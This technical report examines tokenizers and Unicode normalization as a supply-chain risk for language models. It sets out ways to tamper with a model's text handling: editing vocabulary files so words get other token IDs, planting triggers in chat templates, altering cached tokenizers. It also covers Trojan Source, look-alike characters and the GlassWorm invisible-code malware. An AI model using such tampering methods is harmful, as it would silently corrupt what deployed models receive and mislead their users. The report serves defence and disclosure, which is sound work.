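# Tokenizer and Text Normalization Code as a Supply Chain Risk for Language Models

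## How text becomes tokens and who supplies the rules

A tokenizer is the software that turns text into the whole numbers a language model computes with, and turns the model's output back into text. Each number, called a token ID, stands for one token: a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. The vocabulary is the table that pairs each token's text with its ID. A language model receives a list of IDs, calculates which IDs are likely to come next, adds one of them to the list and repeats. The model has no other access to the text, so everything a person types to a chatbot, and everything the chatbot writes back, goes through the tokenizer.

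Few developers write their own tokenizer. Most download one as a handful of small files alongside a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run it with a shared open-source library. A supply chain attack harms users by altering a component that they obtain from someone else and trust. The tokenizer is an unusual target because altering it can change the message that reaches the model without changing the weights or the text the user typed. Accidental errors in the same software can have the same effect.

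### One sentence from keyboard to model and back

When someone types "Hello world" into a chat application, the application holds the text as eleven code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The H is U+0048, the e is U+0065, and the space is U+0020. UTF-8, the usual encoding for storage and transmission, represents each code point with one to four bytes. Each character in "Hello world" takes one byte, an é takes two, and most Chinese characters take three.

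A chat application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with some content and a role (user, assistant, or system for standing instructions). A chat template, a small program that comes with the tokenizer, combines the list into a single string and inserts control tokens, which are reserved tokens that mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public hub for sharing models, gives an example in *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) using SmolLM3-3B, a small open chat model. Given one user message, the template produces a system block that the user did not write, followed by a marker, the message, a closing marker, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

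Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a page about its training library TRL, reproduces Qwen2's short template. The template loops over the messages and, if the first one is not a system message, adds "You are a helpful assistant." as a system message, so the string contains words that nobody typed. Newer templates also handle reasoning blocks, tool descriptions, tool calls with their responses, and images, audio and video, according to NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*.

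The string then enters the tokenizer itself. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026), a paper on faster tokenization for coding agents, describes the order of steps in a typical server. The software first searches the string for control tokens and other reserved strings. It immediately converts each match into a single ID and passes only the ordinary text between matches to the later steps.

Those stretches pass through normalization, which rewrites text into a standard form, for instance by merging a letter and a separate accent into one character. *Components*, the reference page for Hugging Face's tokenizers library, lists several options, including the four Unicode normal forms, lowercasing, accent removal, plain search-and-replace and using no normalizer. SmolLM3's tokenizer keeps the capital H in this example, whereas a lowercasing tokenizer would output "hello world".

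Pretokenization then cuts the text into chunks by a fixed rule, usually a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). No token can cross the edge of a chunk. The Llama 3 pattern appears in *llama-vocab.cpp*, a source file in llama.cpp, which is a popular program for running models on one's own machine. The pattern groups a run of letters with at most one other character before it, and cuts digits into groups of up to three. "Hello world" therefore becomes "Hello" and " world", with the space attached to the second chunk.

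Many tokenizers also replace every byte with a visible stand-in character at this point. As Hugging Face notes, the alphabet then has 256 symbols instead of more than 130,000 Unicode characters, and no input falls outside it. SKaiNET's *Tokenizer Internals* explains that bytes 0 to 32 map to characters starting at U+0100, so a space (byte 32) becomes Ġ (U+0120). Developers who print their tokens therefore see "Ġworld" when "world" has a space before it.

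Byte-pair encoding (BPE) forms the tokens within each chunk. During tokenizer training, the algorithm finds the adjacent pair of symbols that occurs most often in a text collection, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. The merge list records these joins in order. In use, the tokenizer starts from single symbols and always makes the available join that ranks highest in the list. For example, if an invented list ranks H+e first, l+l second, He+ll third and Hell+o fourth, the five symbols of "Hello" become four, then three, two and one. Zhang and Cao describe a shortcut in some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, which output a chunk's ID without merging if the whole chunk is already in the vocabulary.

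SmolLM3's vocabulary maps "Hello" to ID 9906 and "Ġworld" to 1917. The last component, the post-processor, may then add IDs that mark the start and end of the sequence. If the chat template has already written those markers, they appear twice, which Hugging Face warns can hurt the model's performance.

The model uses each ID to look up one row in a table of learned vectors, and the rest of the network uses those vectors to compute a score for every ID in the vocabulary. The serving software picks one ID, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches an end marker. Decoding then reverses the tokenization steps. The software looks up the text for each ID in the vocabulary, the decoder turns stand-in characters back into bytes, and the bytes are converted to readable characters. For example, the IDs 9906 and 1917 decode to "Hello world".

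### Two halves and a whole

Keeping a long text's old token IDs and tokenizing only what has been added may not give the same result as tokenizing the whole text again. The shortcut is attractive for coding agents, which resend the whole transcript of a session each time they add a little to it. In the 153,951 calls that Zhang and Cao collected, the median call added about 1,400 characters to a context of roughly 86,000 to 123,000 tokens, depending on the agent.

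Their counterexample uses the Llama-3.1-8B tokenizer and two requests, the first ending in "pipe" and the second adding "line". The tokenizer encodes " pipeline" (with its leading space) as one token, but it produces two tokens, " pipe" and "line", when the halves are tokenized separately. With tok for the tokenizer and ‖ for concatenation, tok(A) ‖ tok(B) can differ from tok(A ‖ B). Adding B can move the edge of A's last chunk, and BPE may then make different joins inside the new chunk.

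Both versions decode to the same word, so reading the decoded text won't reveal the mismatch. But the model has received a different sequence, in which every later token has shifted by one position. The mismatch also slows servers down, because they cache the model's earlier computations and look them up by token IDs, and one changed ID makes the cached work after it useless.

Going back a fixed distance and retokenizing the end of the old text does not solve the problem either. Zhang and Cao found counterexamples to every fixed-distance rule they formulated, because the way a tokenizer handles digits, spaces and line breaks can let new text change tokens further back than any chosen limit. They instead require their system to match the output of a reference tokenizer, the exact version used to train the model, run on the full text. This strict standard is useful for the rest of this report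 because a tokenizer can produce legible tokens that are still wrong if they differ from the reference output.

### Where the rules live

The rules for turning text into tokens are partly data that a model's publisher supplies and partly program code that arrives separately. The division also depends on the format. Models from the Hugging Face hub usually come as a folder of files, whereas GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, packs weights, vocabulary and chat template into one file.

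| Step | Hugging Face package | GGUF file with llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | `tokenizer_config.json`, or a separate template file | `tokenizer.chat_template` |
| Control tokens | `tokenizer_config.json` and `tokenizer.json` | a type for each token, plus keys for special token IDs |
| Normalization | choice of normalizer in `tokenizer.json`; the rewriting in library code | no standard key for it; library code |
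| Pretokenization | pattern in `tokenizer.json`; regular-expression engine in the library | a type name in the file; the pattern in compiled code |
| BPE merging | merge list in `tokenizer.json` | `tokenizer.ggml.merges` |
| Token IDs | vocabulary in `tokenizer.json` | `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` |
| Decoding | choice of decoder in `tokenizer.json`; library code | vocabulary in the file; library code |

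The Hugging Face column shows the arrangement since version 5 of Transformers, the company's main model library. According to the *Transformers v5 release notes*, that version moved the named special tokens into `tokenizer_config.json` and the tokens that developers add after training into `tokenizer.json`, though the library still accepts the older files. Templates can be stored in either of two places, and the documentation for *chat template*, a Rust package, lists a loader for each.

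Developers rarely open these files. They call a function, AutoTokenizer, with the name of a model. As Hugging Face describes it, the function fetches `tokenizer_config.json` from the hub or a local folder, finds the model type there, and loads the matching tokenizer class. The class then hands the work to one of four backends. According to the *Transformers v5 release notes*, the choice depends on which files and other packages are present, so the same line of code can run different software on two machines. Until version 5, the library kept two implementations of many tokenizers, one in Python and one in Rust, and Hugging Face acknowledges that discrepancies between them led to subtle bugs.

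GGUF files are not fully self-contained. The specification, *gguf.md*, provides keys for the tokens, the merge list, the special token IDs and the type of each token (normal, control, byte and so on), but it warns that llama.cpp's tokenization "may have lower accuracy than the original tokenizer". The source code shows one reason: the file stores a name instead of the splitting pattern itself, and llama.cpp uses that name to select a pattern from its own code. The name is stored under the key `tokenizer.ggml.pre`, which was introduced in a llama.cpp change titled *llama3 custom regex split*.

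The version of llama.cpp bundled in a May 2026 package lists 48 such names. Several families share a pattern, and a default applies when no name matches. Some patterns are adapted from the original in `tokenizer.json`. According to a comment beside one of them, a developer changed part of the expression "to avoid errors" and was unsure whether the change needed fixing. A user can't find these rules by inspecting a GGUF file, because they are part of the installed version of llama.cpp.

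Whoever makes a GGUF file runs a conversion script that identifies the model's tokenizer by comparing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, with a list of known ones. The script stops with an error if it finds no match. In llama.cpp's *Add phi-2 tokenizer*, a contributor adds the hash for Microsoft's phi-2 model, and a reviewer points out that the main program needs a matching change. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also shows how to load a tokenizer from a GGUF file, using an example from a third party who had repackaged the model. Before a tokenizer reaches its user, it may have been handled by the original developer, a converter and the maintainers of two libraries.

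Tokenizer libraries rely on rules that few people think of as part of a tokenizer. For example, a pattern that matches "a run of letters" depends on a table of which code points are letters. *tokenizers 0.23.1* (Moi and Patry), the Rust library behind most Hugging Face tokenizers, has 28 direct dependencies, four of them optional. Its default regular-expression engine is Oniguruma, but builds that run in a web browser use a different one. Separate packages supply Unicode normalization, text segmentation and character categories. Rust's build tool treats a version entry such as 1.10 as that version or any later compatible one, so two builds of the same release can contain different dependency code.

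Differences at this depth are rare, but Zhang and Cao found one. Three components of their system used character tables from Unicode 15.0 while the reference tokenizer used 16.0, and the two versions differed on about 9,700 code points. About 60 million checks on synthetic text missed the problem because the programs that generated the text used the older tables and could never produce the affected characters, but two hours of testing on real web text exposed it. They also compared Gigatoken, a fast open-source tokenizer, with the reference on real text and found 558 mismatches in about 42 billion comparisons. Differing Unicode versions caused every mismatch they archived.

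An ordinary user would never notice at that rate. But matching files are not enough to establish that two tokenizers are the same. Zhang and Cao register each tokenizer version by a hash of its added-token rules, normalization settings, splitting rules, vocabulary and merge list, and they take the character tables directly from the reference engine.

### Why the mapping stays fixed, and why so many models share it

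The number 1917 is an arbitrary label for " world". During training, the model adjusted row 1917 of its vector table whenever " world" appeared in the text, and the rest of the network learned to use that row, so the numbering became part of the weights. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a post by the company's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find weaknesses), warns that the weights stay tied to one mapping, while the mapping is stored in a plain-text file that anyone with sufficient access can edit far more easily than the weights.

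A model also depends on the control tokens it was trained with. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both built on Mistral-7B, but their developers trained them with different control tokens around the user's messages. According to Hugging Face, the models "would have drastically worse performance" if these tokens were swapped. A chat template that works for one model can therefore be wrong for another with the same base model.

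This dependence explains why developers usually adjust a model's weights but keep its tokenizer. A team that adapts an existing model to medicine or law starts from weights that already fit the existing tokenizer. New tokens need new rows, which start untrained. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes the work involved: choosing the tokens, choosing starting values for their rows, and often training those rows alone before the rest of the model. Some teams do add tokens, including one that extended the Llama 2 vocabulary from 32,000 to 61,000 tokens for Arabic. But because most keep the tokenizer they start with, NVIDIA estimates that a single tokenizer may serve "hundreds of derivative models".

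Tokenizer code spreads in a similar way. According to the *Transformers v5 release notes*, LayoutLM and LXMert now use BERT's tokenizer class, and MT5 uses T5's. A fault in a widely shared tokenizer can affect many products with unrelated owners.

Sharing also helps defenders. If most derived models keep their parent's tokenizer, defenders can use the parent's copy as a baseline, and a publisher whose `tokenizer.json` differs from it should be able to explain why. However, two files can differ byte for byte and still encode text identically, because version 5 of Transformers uses a new file layout when it saves an old tokenizer.

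### Who is in a position to change the rules

The publisher of a model package controls all of the data in it. Publishers include the original developer, anyone who uploads an adapted version, and anyone who converts a model to GGUF and offers the result for download. A malicious publisher can tamper with the package without breaking into anything. They can edit the vocabulary so that a word gets another word's number, or plant a trigger in the chat template, and wait for people to install the package. The damage extends to everyone who downloads that copy and to models that others build on it, but users of a clean copy of the same model are safe. A publisher could also tamper with the weights, but editing a text file is easier and takes no training run.

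A contributor to a library or one of its dependencies can change the code that processes text. This person might maintain a regular-expression engine, a Unicode package or the tokenizer library itself, or might have stolen a maintainer's account. Their changes apply to every model that uses the code but leave the model packages untouched, so comparing `tokenizer.json` with a trusted copy won't detect them. Open code review can catch harmful changes, but how well it works depends on how closely people read changes to packages that few of them know they use. With version 5, the Transformers team announced that minor releases would come every week instead of every five weeks, which brings fixes sooner but leaves less time to examine each release.

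An attacker with write access to a local cache or build process can alter an organisation's copy of a tokenizer after download. Hugging Face's software stores downloaded tokenizer files in a local folder, and NVIDIA points out that an attacker who can write to that folder, or redirect the software to another one, controls the mapping between text and tokens. The same applies to the process that builds a container, the sealed bundle of software that many companies deploy to their servers. In these attacks, the public package and the library remain unaltered. Checks on stored files can miss the change if it happens after the check or if the software loads a different folder, so NVIDIA recommends checking integrity while the application is running.

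NVIDIA presents the tokenizer edit as one step in a longer attack by someone who already has the necessary privileges. An intruder with this much access may not need to edit the tokenizer, but the edit is appealing because it changes so little else. The weights still match their published hash, the application code is unchanged, and an investigator whose logs record only text may see nothing except a model behaving oddly.

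A user who only types strange text can do none of this. They can send look-alike letters from another alphabet, invisible characters, or rare strings that make the model behave erratically, but the genuine tokenizer still processes them according to its rules. The text affects only conversations that contain it, including those in which a model reads it from a web page or document. The defences also differ, because hashes and signatures on tokenizer files do not stop odd input, and an input filter cannot repair a corrupted vocabulary.

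That distinction affects how relevant *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* is to supply chains. In January 2026, Alqahtani and colleagues argued that the field treats tokenization as a preprocessing step when it is a central design decision. They want developers to document their tokenizer choices, and to test and revise the tokenizer together with the model. Most of their reasons concern language and cost. A tokenizer fitted to English breaks words of many other languages into more pieces, so users of those languages pay for longer sequences on every request while the model is in service. They consider reusing a tokenizer a sensible default where compatibility matters, but they want developers to treat reuse as a hypothesis and test it. Several of the checks they propose, such as searches for badly trained tokens and other anomalies in the vocabulary, work on existing models without retraining.

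The paper's one paragraph on security names adversarial token sequences, prompt injection (text that hides instructions in a model's input) and look-alike characters, all of which someone can attempt by typing text into a model with an unaltered tokenizer. Its remedies extend beyond those threats: adversarial testing, controlled preprocessing, careful handling of special tokens, and "rigorous auditing and versioning". The paper is conceptual, contains no new experiments, presents its claims as hypotheses, and gives no evidence about tampered files. Better reasons for its advice on versioning are the ease of editing that NVIDIA describes and the Unicode tables that made Zhang and Cao's components inconsistent even though no one had changed a file.

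## Unicode text that people and machines read differently

Code review protects a tokenizer library only if the text on the reviewer's screen matches the text that the compiler processes. Unicode does not guarantee a match, because a file stores code points, a screen displays shapes, and different code points can produce the same shapes. Most security advisories on the subject concern three properties of Unicode that ordinary writing depends on: some characters change the order in which others appear, some look like others, and some are invisible.

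### Order, resemblance and invisibility

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, English and Russian from left to right, and many documents mix the two. A file stores characters in logical order, roughly the order in which someone would read them aloud, and Unicode's Bidirectional Algorithm determines where each one appears on the screen. A writer can correct a wrong result by inserting invisible direction controls, whose effect stops at the end of the line. *Trojan Source*, a paper by Boucher and Anderson on hiding flaws in source code, lists nine of these controls. An override can make the stored letters a, b, c appear as c, b, a. An isolate makes a passage move as a unit, and a writer can nest isolates to display the pieces of a line in almost any order.

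Reordering can also happen without control characters. Many reports overlooked this, according to *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022). *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), a standard from the Unicode Consortium, gives an example in the programming language Ada. A loop appears to run from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last, but the file stores the two letters in the opposite order, so the range is empty and the loop never runs.

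Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, exist because Unicode gives letters from different scripts separate code points even when they share a shape. For example, the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A are three characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36* (2014) explains that older encodings kept such letters separate, so merging them would have lost information in conversion, and that letters that look the same may have different lowercase forms. It also notes that visual spoofing is possible in ASCII, the old 128-character set for English. In July 2000, fraudsters imitated PayPal's web address by replacing the final l with a capital I. The draft calls Unicode's new forms of visual spoofing "a matter of degree and not kind", but the difference in degree was considerable because Unicode had over 107,000 characters at the time.

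In source code, one such letter can change a calculation. Another Consortium example is a short C program that appears to fill a whole table with zeros. Its inner loop counts with a Cyrillic letter that looks like i, but the line that writes the zeros uses the Latin i, so the program clears only one cell in each row, along the diagonal.

Invisible characters include the zero-width space, the joiners that control whether neighbouring letters connect, and the variation selectors, which choose between forms of the character before them. Two strings that differ only by one of these characters can look identical but fail an equality test. Many languages need these characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, removing the joiner from the name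 of Sri Lanka leaves a spelling that readers would not accept.

Normalization removes some of these differences, but it does not convert a Cyrillic letter to the Latin letter it resembles. A tokenizer, like a compiler, works on stored code points, so a language model can receive text that differs from what a person sees. A safety filter can fail for the same reason.

### The Trojan Source attack

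Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, disclosed their attack in November 2021 and presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. Earlier work on untrustworthy compilers had asked whether a compiler might insert a flaw that the source code lacks. Boucher and Anderson instead changed how the source code appears, without modifying the compiler.

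Most languages reject stray control characters in code but accept almost any character inside comments and strings. The compiler finds the end of a comment or string by reading characters in stored order. The Bidirectional Algorithm does not take those boundaries into account and can move characters across them on the screen. Random reordering would look like garbage and alert a reviewer, so the attacker writes the line to display as a valid program too. The reviewer then approves a different program from the one the compiler processes.

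The paper describes three effects. In the first, a return statement that looks like part of a comment is live code, so the function stops early. The paper's example appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100, but the balance stays at 100. In the second, a security check that looks active is part of a comment, so the program skips it. In the third, a string contains more than it appears to, so a comparison between two strings that look equal fails.

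An attacker must get text into the target's code, for example by proposing a change to the project or one of its dependencies. Posting a code sample on a question-and-answer site may be enough, since Unicode direction controls survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems.

Boucher and Anderson built working examples in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Each program appears to print nothing, but it prints a message that the user is an administrator. All twelve languages were vulnerable, although some of the disguises required slightly unusual formatting that a careful reader might question. Only Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, had any defence beforehand. Its compiler rejected overrides and embeddings but accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack. The results were the same with a Chinese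 and an Israeli text encoding as with UTF-8.

In October 2021 they also examined ten code editors and three code-hosting websites on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, where available. Visual Studio Code and Atom displayed the deceptive version on every system. GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab did so in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, while Safari put the text in the wrong order. Sublime Text ignored the control characters, and IntelliJ showed them. Vim displayed their code points on macOS and Ubuntu but garbled the line on Windows. A reviewer's protection therefore depended on which program they used, and the sites where much open-source review takes place offered no protection.

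Look-alike characters also worked in ten of the twelve languages, all but Assembly and Solidity. The researchers defined two functions whose names appeared identical, one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic letter of the same shape. They suggest that an attacker could replace a password function with a look-alike that leaks the password and then returns the correct result. GNU's C and C++ compilers stopped with an error, and Rust's compiler warned about the mixed scripts. Nearly every compiler rejected invisible characters in function names.

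### Nineteen suppliers and two CVEs

Boucher and Anderson sent the first reports on July 25, 2021, with a 99-day embargo to allow time for repairs. They contacted nineteen companies and organisations, all of which confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch. Eleven of the nineteen had programmes that pay for reports of security flaws, and five of those paid, at an average of $2,246.40.

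Recipients tended to close the report immediately if the flaw was of an unfamiliar kind. Reports worked better when they named the recipient's product and described the harm to it than when they described the general problem. On September 9 the researchers brought in CERT/CC, a US-sponsored centre that coordinates such disclosures. It accepted the case the same day, set up a shared discussion board for the suppliers and added three more suppliers. On October 18 the researchers alerted a mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems.

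That day MITRE, which runs the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, issued CVE-2021-42574 for the direction controls and CVE-2021-42694 for the look-alikes. It filed both against the Unicode specification, although others made the affected software.

The suppliers' responses varied widely, as Boucher and Anderson record:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | warning banner; displays direction controls as code points |
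| Bitbucket | displays direction controls as code points |
| GitLab | displays direction controls and possible look-alikes |
| Visual Studio Code | displays both by default |
| Emacs | highlights suspicious use of direction controls |
| Rust compiler | stops with an error on unescaped direction controls |
| GCC (C and C++ compiler) | new warning, on by default |
| LLVM (C and C++ compiler) | check in a separate tool; no compiler warning, for performance reasons |
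| Java | the team called it a matter for editors |

To check whether anyone had already used the method, the researchers asked GitHub to search more than a billion public commits (recorded changes to code) from January to mid-October 2021 for direction controls left unclosed inside a comment or string. The search found 7,444 commits, with 2,096 distinct files still online, and 98.8% of the results were false positives. Many came from right-to-left languages or from tools that insert controls carelessly. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript, a security tool's test example, and public tests of the technique by two recipients of the confidential report. Volunteers who searched every package submitted to Rust's public registry found no attacks.

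Despite the high false-positive rate, someone could review every warning in most projects that scan for these characters, because the search flagged fewer than one commit in 130,000. A project that handles Arabic or Hebrew text every day would see more warnings.

### What the Unicode Consortium advised before and after

The Unicode Consortium began work on look-alike web addresses and other identifiers in 2004. An identifier is a name that must refer to one thing, such as a domain or a program variable. The Consortium's Unicode Technical Report #36 explains the risks of look-alikes, and its Unicode Technical Standard #39 defines tests for them.

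The 2010 version of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* already had a section on spoofing with right-to-left text, but its examples were web addresses. It advised programmers who define identifiers for a language to limit them to a recommended set of characters and to normalize names before comparing them. That advice did not cover comments and strings, where Trojan Source hides its control characters. According to a notice on the report's page, nobody has maintained it since 2014, and its recommendations may conflict with newer standards.

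Standard #39 remains current, with a new version in August 2026. Its main test reduces each string to a skeleton by splitting accented characters into letter and accent, deleting characters that normally display as nothing, replacing each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group, and splitting accents again. The test treats two strings as confusable if their skeletons are identical. "Scope" in Latin letters and its all-Cyrillic imitation have the same skeleton, so the test detects them even though neither string mixes scripts. A later extension, bidiSkeleton, first puts the characters into display order, so it also detects names that look alike only because of reordering.

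Skeletons are for comparison, and software should not store or display them in place of the original text. The look-alike table covers about 6,565 characters, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The table and NFKC, one of the four Unicode normal forms, give different results for those 31 characters, so a developer who treats the two as interchangeable will get some comparisons wrong.

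In January 2022, Mark Davis, a cofounder of the Unicode Consortium, and three colleagues proposed a working group on source code. The group made its first changes to existing specifications that September and finished with a new standard, #55, in 2023. Davis (2023) admits in *Source Code Handling* that the earlier guidance was written for specialists in international text, not for people who write compilers and editors.

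Standard #55 describes a fourth danger, the line break. Unicode has several characters that can end a line, and programs differ in which ones they recognise. If an editor starts a new line where the compiler does not, a safety check can appear on its own line while the compiler treats it as part of the comment above. The standard recommends that language designers recognise the same line endings as editors do, or forbid the others even inside comments. It also recommends treating names as equal when they differ only in how an accent is encoded, but advises against silently normalizing the contents of strings.

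The standard mainly recommends that editors display code according to its structure. The editor divides each line into units, such as a name, a number or the contents of a string, and keeps those units in a fixed order. Right-to-left text can then rearrange characters within its own unit but cannot move them into another. Visual Studio and recent versions of Visual Studio Code do almost exactly this. The standard also recommends that editors offer a way to show invisible characters without cancelling their effect. In one of its examples, an Arabic string states that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google, but an editor that replaces the invisible direction controls with plain markers displays it as saying that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

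Review tools and linters (programs that check code for likely mistakes) should compare whole names and warn when two names in the same file or project could be mistaken for each other. The Unicode Consortium advises against highlighting every character that resembles an ASCII one. A tool that did so in a Russian or Greek project would mark much of the text, and its users would switch it off. These users are also the most likely to mix scripts by accident, because they switch keyboard layouts as they type.

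Boucher and Anderson think a simple ban on direction controls would be enough in most settings, and they offer a milder rule that forbids only controls left open at the end of a comment or string. The Consortium opposes prohibition because the controls help bidirectional text display correctly and because a ban would not have prevented the Hebrew loop. It recommends a warning when a control's effect crosses from one unit into the next, along with automatic formatting that removes stray marks and inserts the right ones. The milder rule and the warning would catch much the same attacks. A complete ban is easier to write and causes little trouble in a project whose comments are all in English.

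### An old problem, and an editor's problem

Some people who heard about Trojan Source objected that it was not new. Unicode has had direction controls since its first version in 1991, as Davis and colleagues point out, and the Consortium had documented their misuse for years. Criminals had used them to disguise the file extensions of email attachments. One aim of the proposal for the working group was to get the wording of the two CVE entries corrected.

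Although the controls were old and their risk was documented, the same proposal named only a handful of tools that had acted on the documentation. It concluded that compiler and editor developers could not be expected to find it and work out how it applied to them. The tests support that conclusion, since the attack worked in all twelve languages thirty years after the controls appeared. Because almost no tool handled the risk, it remained a practical one, and the disclosure led to fixes that the documentation had not.

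The Java team's view that code editors should handle this has more in its favour. The deception happens on the screen, and the compiler translates exactly what the file contains. Standard #55 largely agrees about reordering. It calls correct display the best remedy and notes that compilers often process machine-generated code that no person will read, for which rules about appearance are useless. Others argue that a compiler's job is to compile, and that extra checks slow it down.

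Source code also appears outside editors, in places such as terminal windows, emailed patches and error messages, and most of these do not detect where a comment ends. Better display cannot distinguish two letters that have the same shape either. A compiler warning reaches everyone who builds the program, whatever software the reviewer used. Boucher and Anderson compare it to the warnings that C compilers already give about a notoriously unsafe input function. Their argument is the stronger one for shared libraries, because maintainers cannot control what their contributors and reviewers have installed. But much of a tokenizer consists of data files that no compiler processes, so a compiler check would not cover them.

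### GlassWorm and code that does not show

In autumn 2025 the security company Koi reported a self-spreading program, which it named GlassWorm, in extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code. SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware* describes how GlassWorm hid its code with invisible Unicode characters. The program stole credentials for GitHub, Git and npm (a registry of JavaScript packages), tried to empty cryptocurrency wallets through 49 browser or wallet extensions, and gave the attackers hidden remote access to the infected machine.

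The campaign reached both Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX, the alternative run by the Eclipse Foundation, according to heise online's *Dangerous and invisible worm found in Visual Studio Code extensions*. An early count by BeyondMachines found 14 infected extensions, but each could have thousands of users or very few. The victims' occupation matters as much as their number, because a developer's stolen credentials can let an attacker publish altered packages under a trusted name.

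Trojan Source rearranges visible text so that a reviewer misreads it, whereas GlassWorm's code was invisible, so a reviewer could scroll past it without noticing. A scanner that looks only for direction controls would miss invisible characters that don't reorder text. The GlassWorm campaign also weakens the case for relying on editors alone to solve the problem, since the attackers delivered their code through editor add-ons.

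### Tokenizer files full of unusual characters

Most software projects could ban all of these characters outside a few translated messages with little disruption, but a tokenizer project can't because its purpose is to handle unusual characters. Its normalization rules have to include the characters they replace, its splitting patterns have to cover unfamiliar spaces and line breaks, and its tests need Arabic, Sinhala and joined emoji. A vocabulary for both Russian and English normally contains the Latin a and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, so checking the whole vocabulary for look-alikes would flag thousands of legitimate pairs.

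In source code, programmers can avoid part of this problem by writing an escape sequence, a plain-text code such as \u200D for the zero-width joiner, instead of the character itself. Boucher and Anderson recommend this for programs that need direction controls, and Davis and colleagues suggest that linters could require it for a wider range of characters. A project could then reject raw invisible characters in its code while its programs still handle those characters correctly. Davis and colleagues warn against applying the rule to files that are not source code.

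Vocabulary files are harder to review. The JSON format of `tokenizer.json` accepts a character either directly or as an escape sequence, so equivalent files can also differ in this way. Some tokenizers replace bytes with visible stand-ins, and a zero-width joiner then appears as three accented Latin letters, which a reviewer can see but is unlikely to recognise. The joiner is invisible in tokenizers that store characters directly. Some tokenizers also mark spaces with U+2581, a low block that is easy to mistake for an underscore. Cleaning up the file automatically could cause further damage, because normalization might turn two distinct entries into one.

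A useful review tool for these files would therefore load both versions, decode any stand-ins, and list each changed entry with its token ID and the name and number of every code point in it. A reviewer could then see when an edit has added an invisible character or replaced a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one, even if the two versions look identical on GitHub.

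## Normalization rules that rewrite text before tokenization

After the chat template assembles the prompt, the normalizer changes the text before it reaches pretokenization and BPE, which only divide it into pieces and assign numbers to them. Developers include a normalizer because people type the same word in different ways, and a model learns more easily if the word always appears in one form. These changes usually go unnoticed, even when they are wrong.

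### The four normal forms

Unicode often provides several ways to store what a reader would call one character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. For example, Ç can be stored as one code point or as a C followed by a combining cedilla. Compatibility equivalents are more loosely related and may look different, such as the ligature ﬁ and the letters f and i, or a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9.

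A normal form chooses one spelling from each set of equivalents. The algorithm splits every composite character into its parts and sorts any accents into a fixed order. The two forms ending in D (for decomposition) stop there, while the two ending in C (for composition) then recombine letters with their accents. A K in the name means that the algorithm replaces compatibility characters as well. The word "ﬁancé", typed with a single-character ligature and a single-character é, comes out differently in each form:

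| Form | Output for "ﬁancé" | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | ﬁ, a, n, c, é | 5 |
| NFD | ﬁ, a, n, c, e, accent | 6 |
| NFKC | f, i, a, n, c, é | 6 |
| NFKD | f, i, a, n, c, e, accent | 7 |

All four Unicode normalization forms lose some information. NFC and NFD turn the ohm sign into the Greek capital omega, so no program can tell afterwards which one the writer typed. That loss rarely matters, because Unicode treats the two as the same character. NFKC and NFKD lose much more. For example, they turn 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium compares them to converting text to capitals, which helps in finding matches but also changes the text, and warns that they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

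None of the forms changes plain ASCII. A developer who tests a normalizer only on unaccented English could therefore conclude that it does nothing.

Normalizing two pieces of text separately and then joining them may also give the wrong result. An "a" at the end of one piece and a combining circumflex at the start of the next are each valid NFC, but in the joined text NFC requires the single character â. Tokenization has the same problem, as in the "pipe" and "line" example.

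### What common tokenizers do

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has one of the most aggressive normalizers in common use. It deletes control characters and turns every kind of whitespace into an ordinary space. The "uncased" versions also convert capitals to lower case and strip accents by splitting accented letters as NFD does and discarding the marks. "Résumé" becomes "resume", and the German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already). BERT is mainly used to classify and compare text, so it seldom has to reproduce the original spelling. Hugging Face's tokenizers library packages these rules as a single component. The library's list of normalizers, which the software company Tessl reproduces, also includes a type called Precompiled.

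The Precompiled type is for tokenizers built with Google's SentencePiece library. SentencePiece's documentation describes the default rule set, nmt_nfkc, as a variant of NFKC with extra rules for spaces. Three other settings, on by default, add a space at the start of the text, collapse repeated spaces into one, and replace each space with a visible marker. Collapsing spaces does little harm to a news article but breaks a Python program, which depends on indentation. Developers can turn these settings off, choose a rule set that changes nothing, or write their own table of replacements. Each line of a custom table gives a sequence of code points and the text that replaces it, and a blank replacement deletes the sequence. If several rules match at the same place, SentencePiece applies the longest.

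SentencePiece implements only part of NFKC and leaves some sequences with several combining marks unchanged. Two libraries that are both described as applying NFKC can therefore produce different text from the same input.

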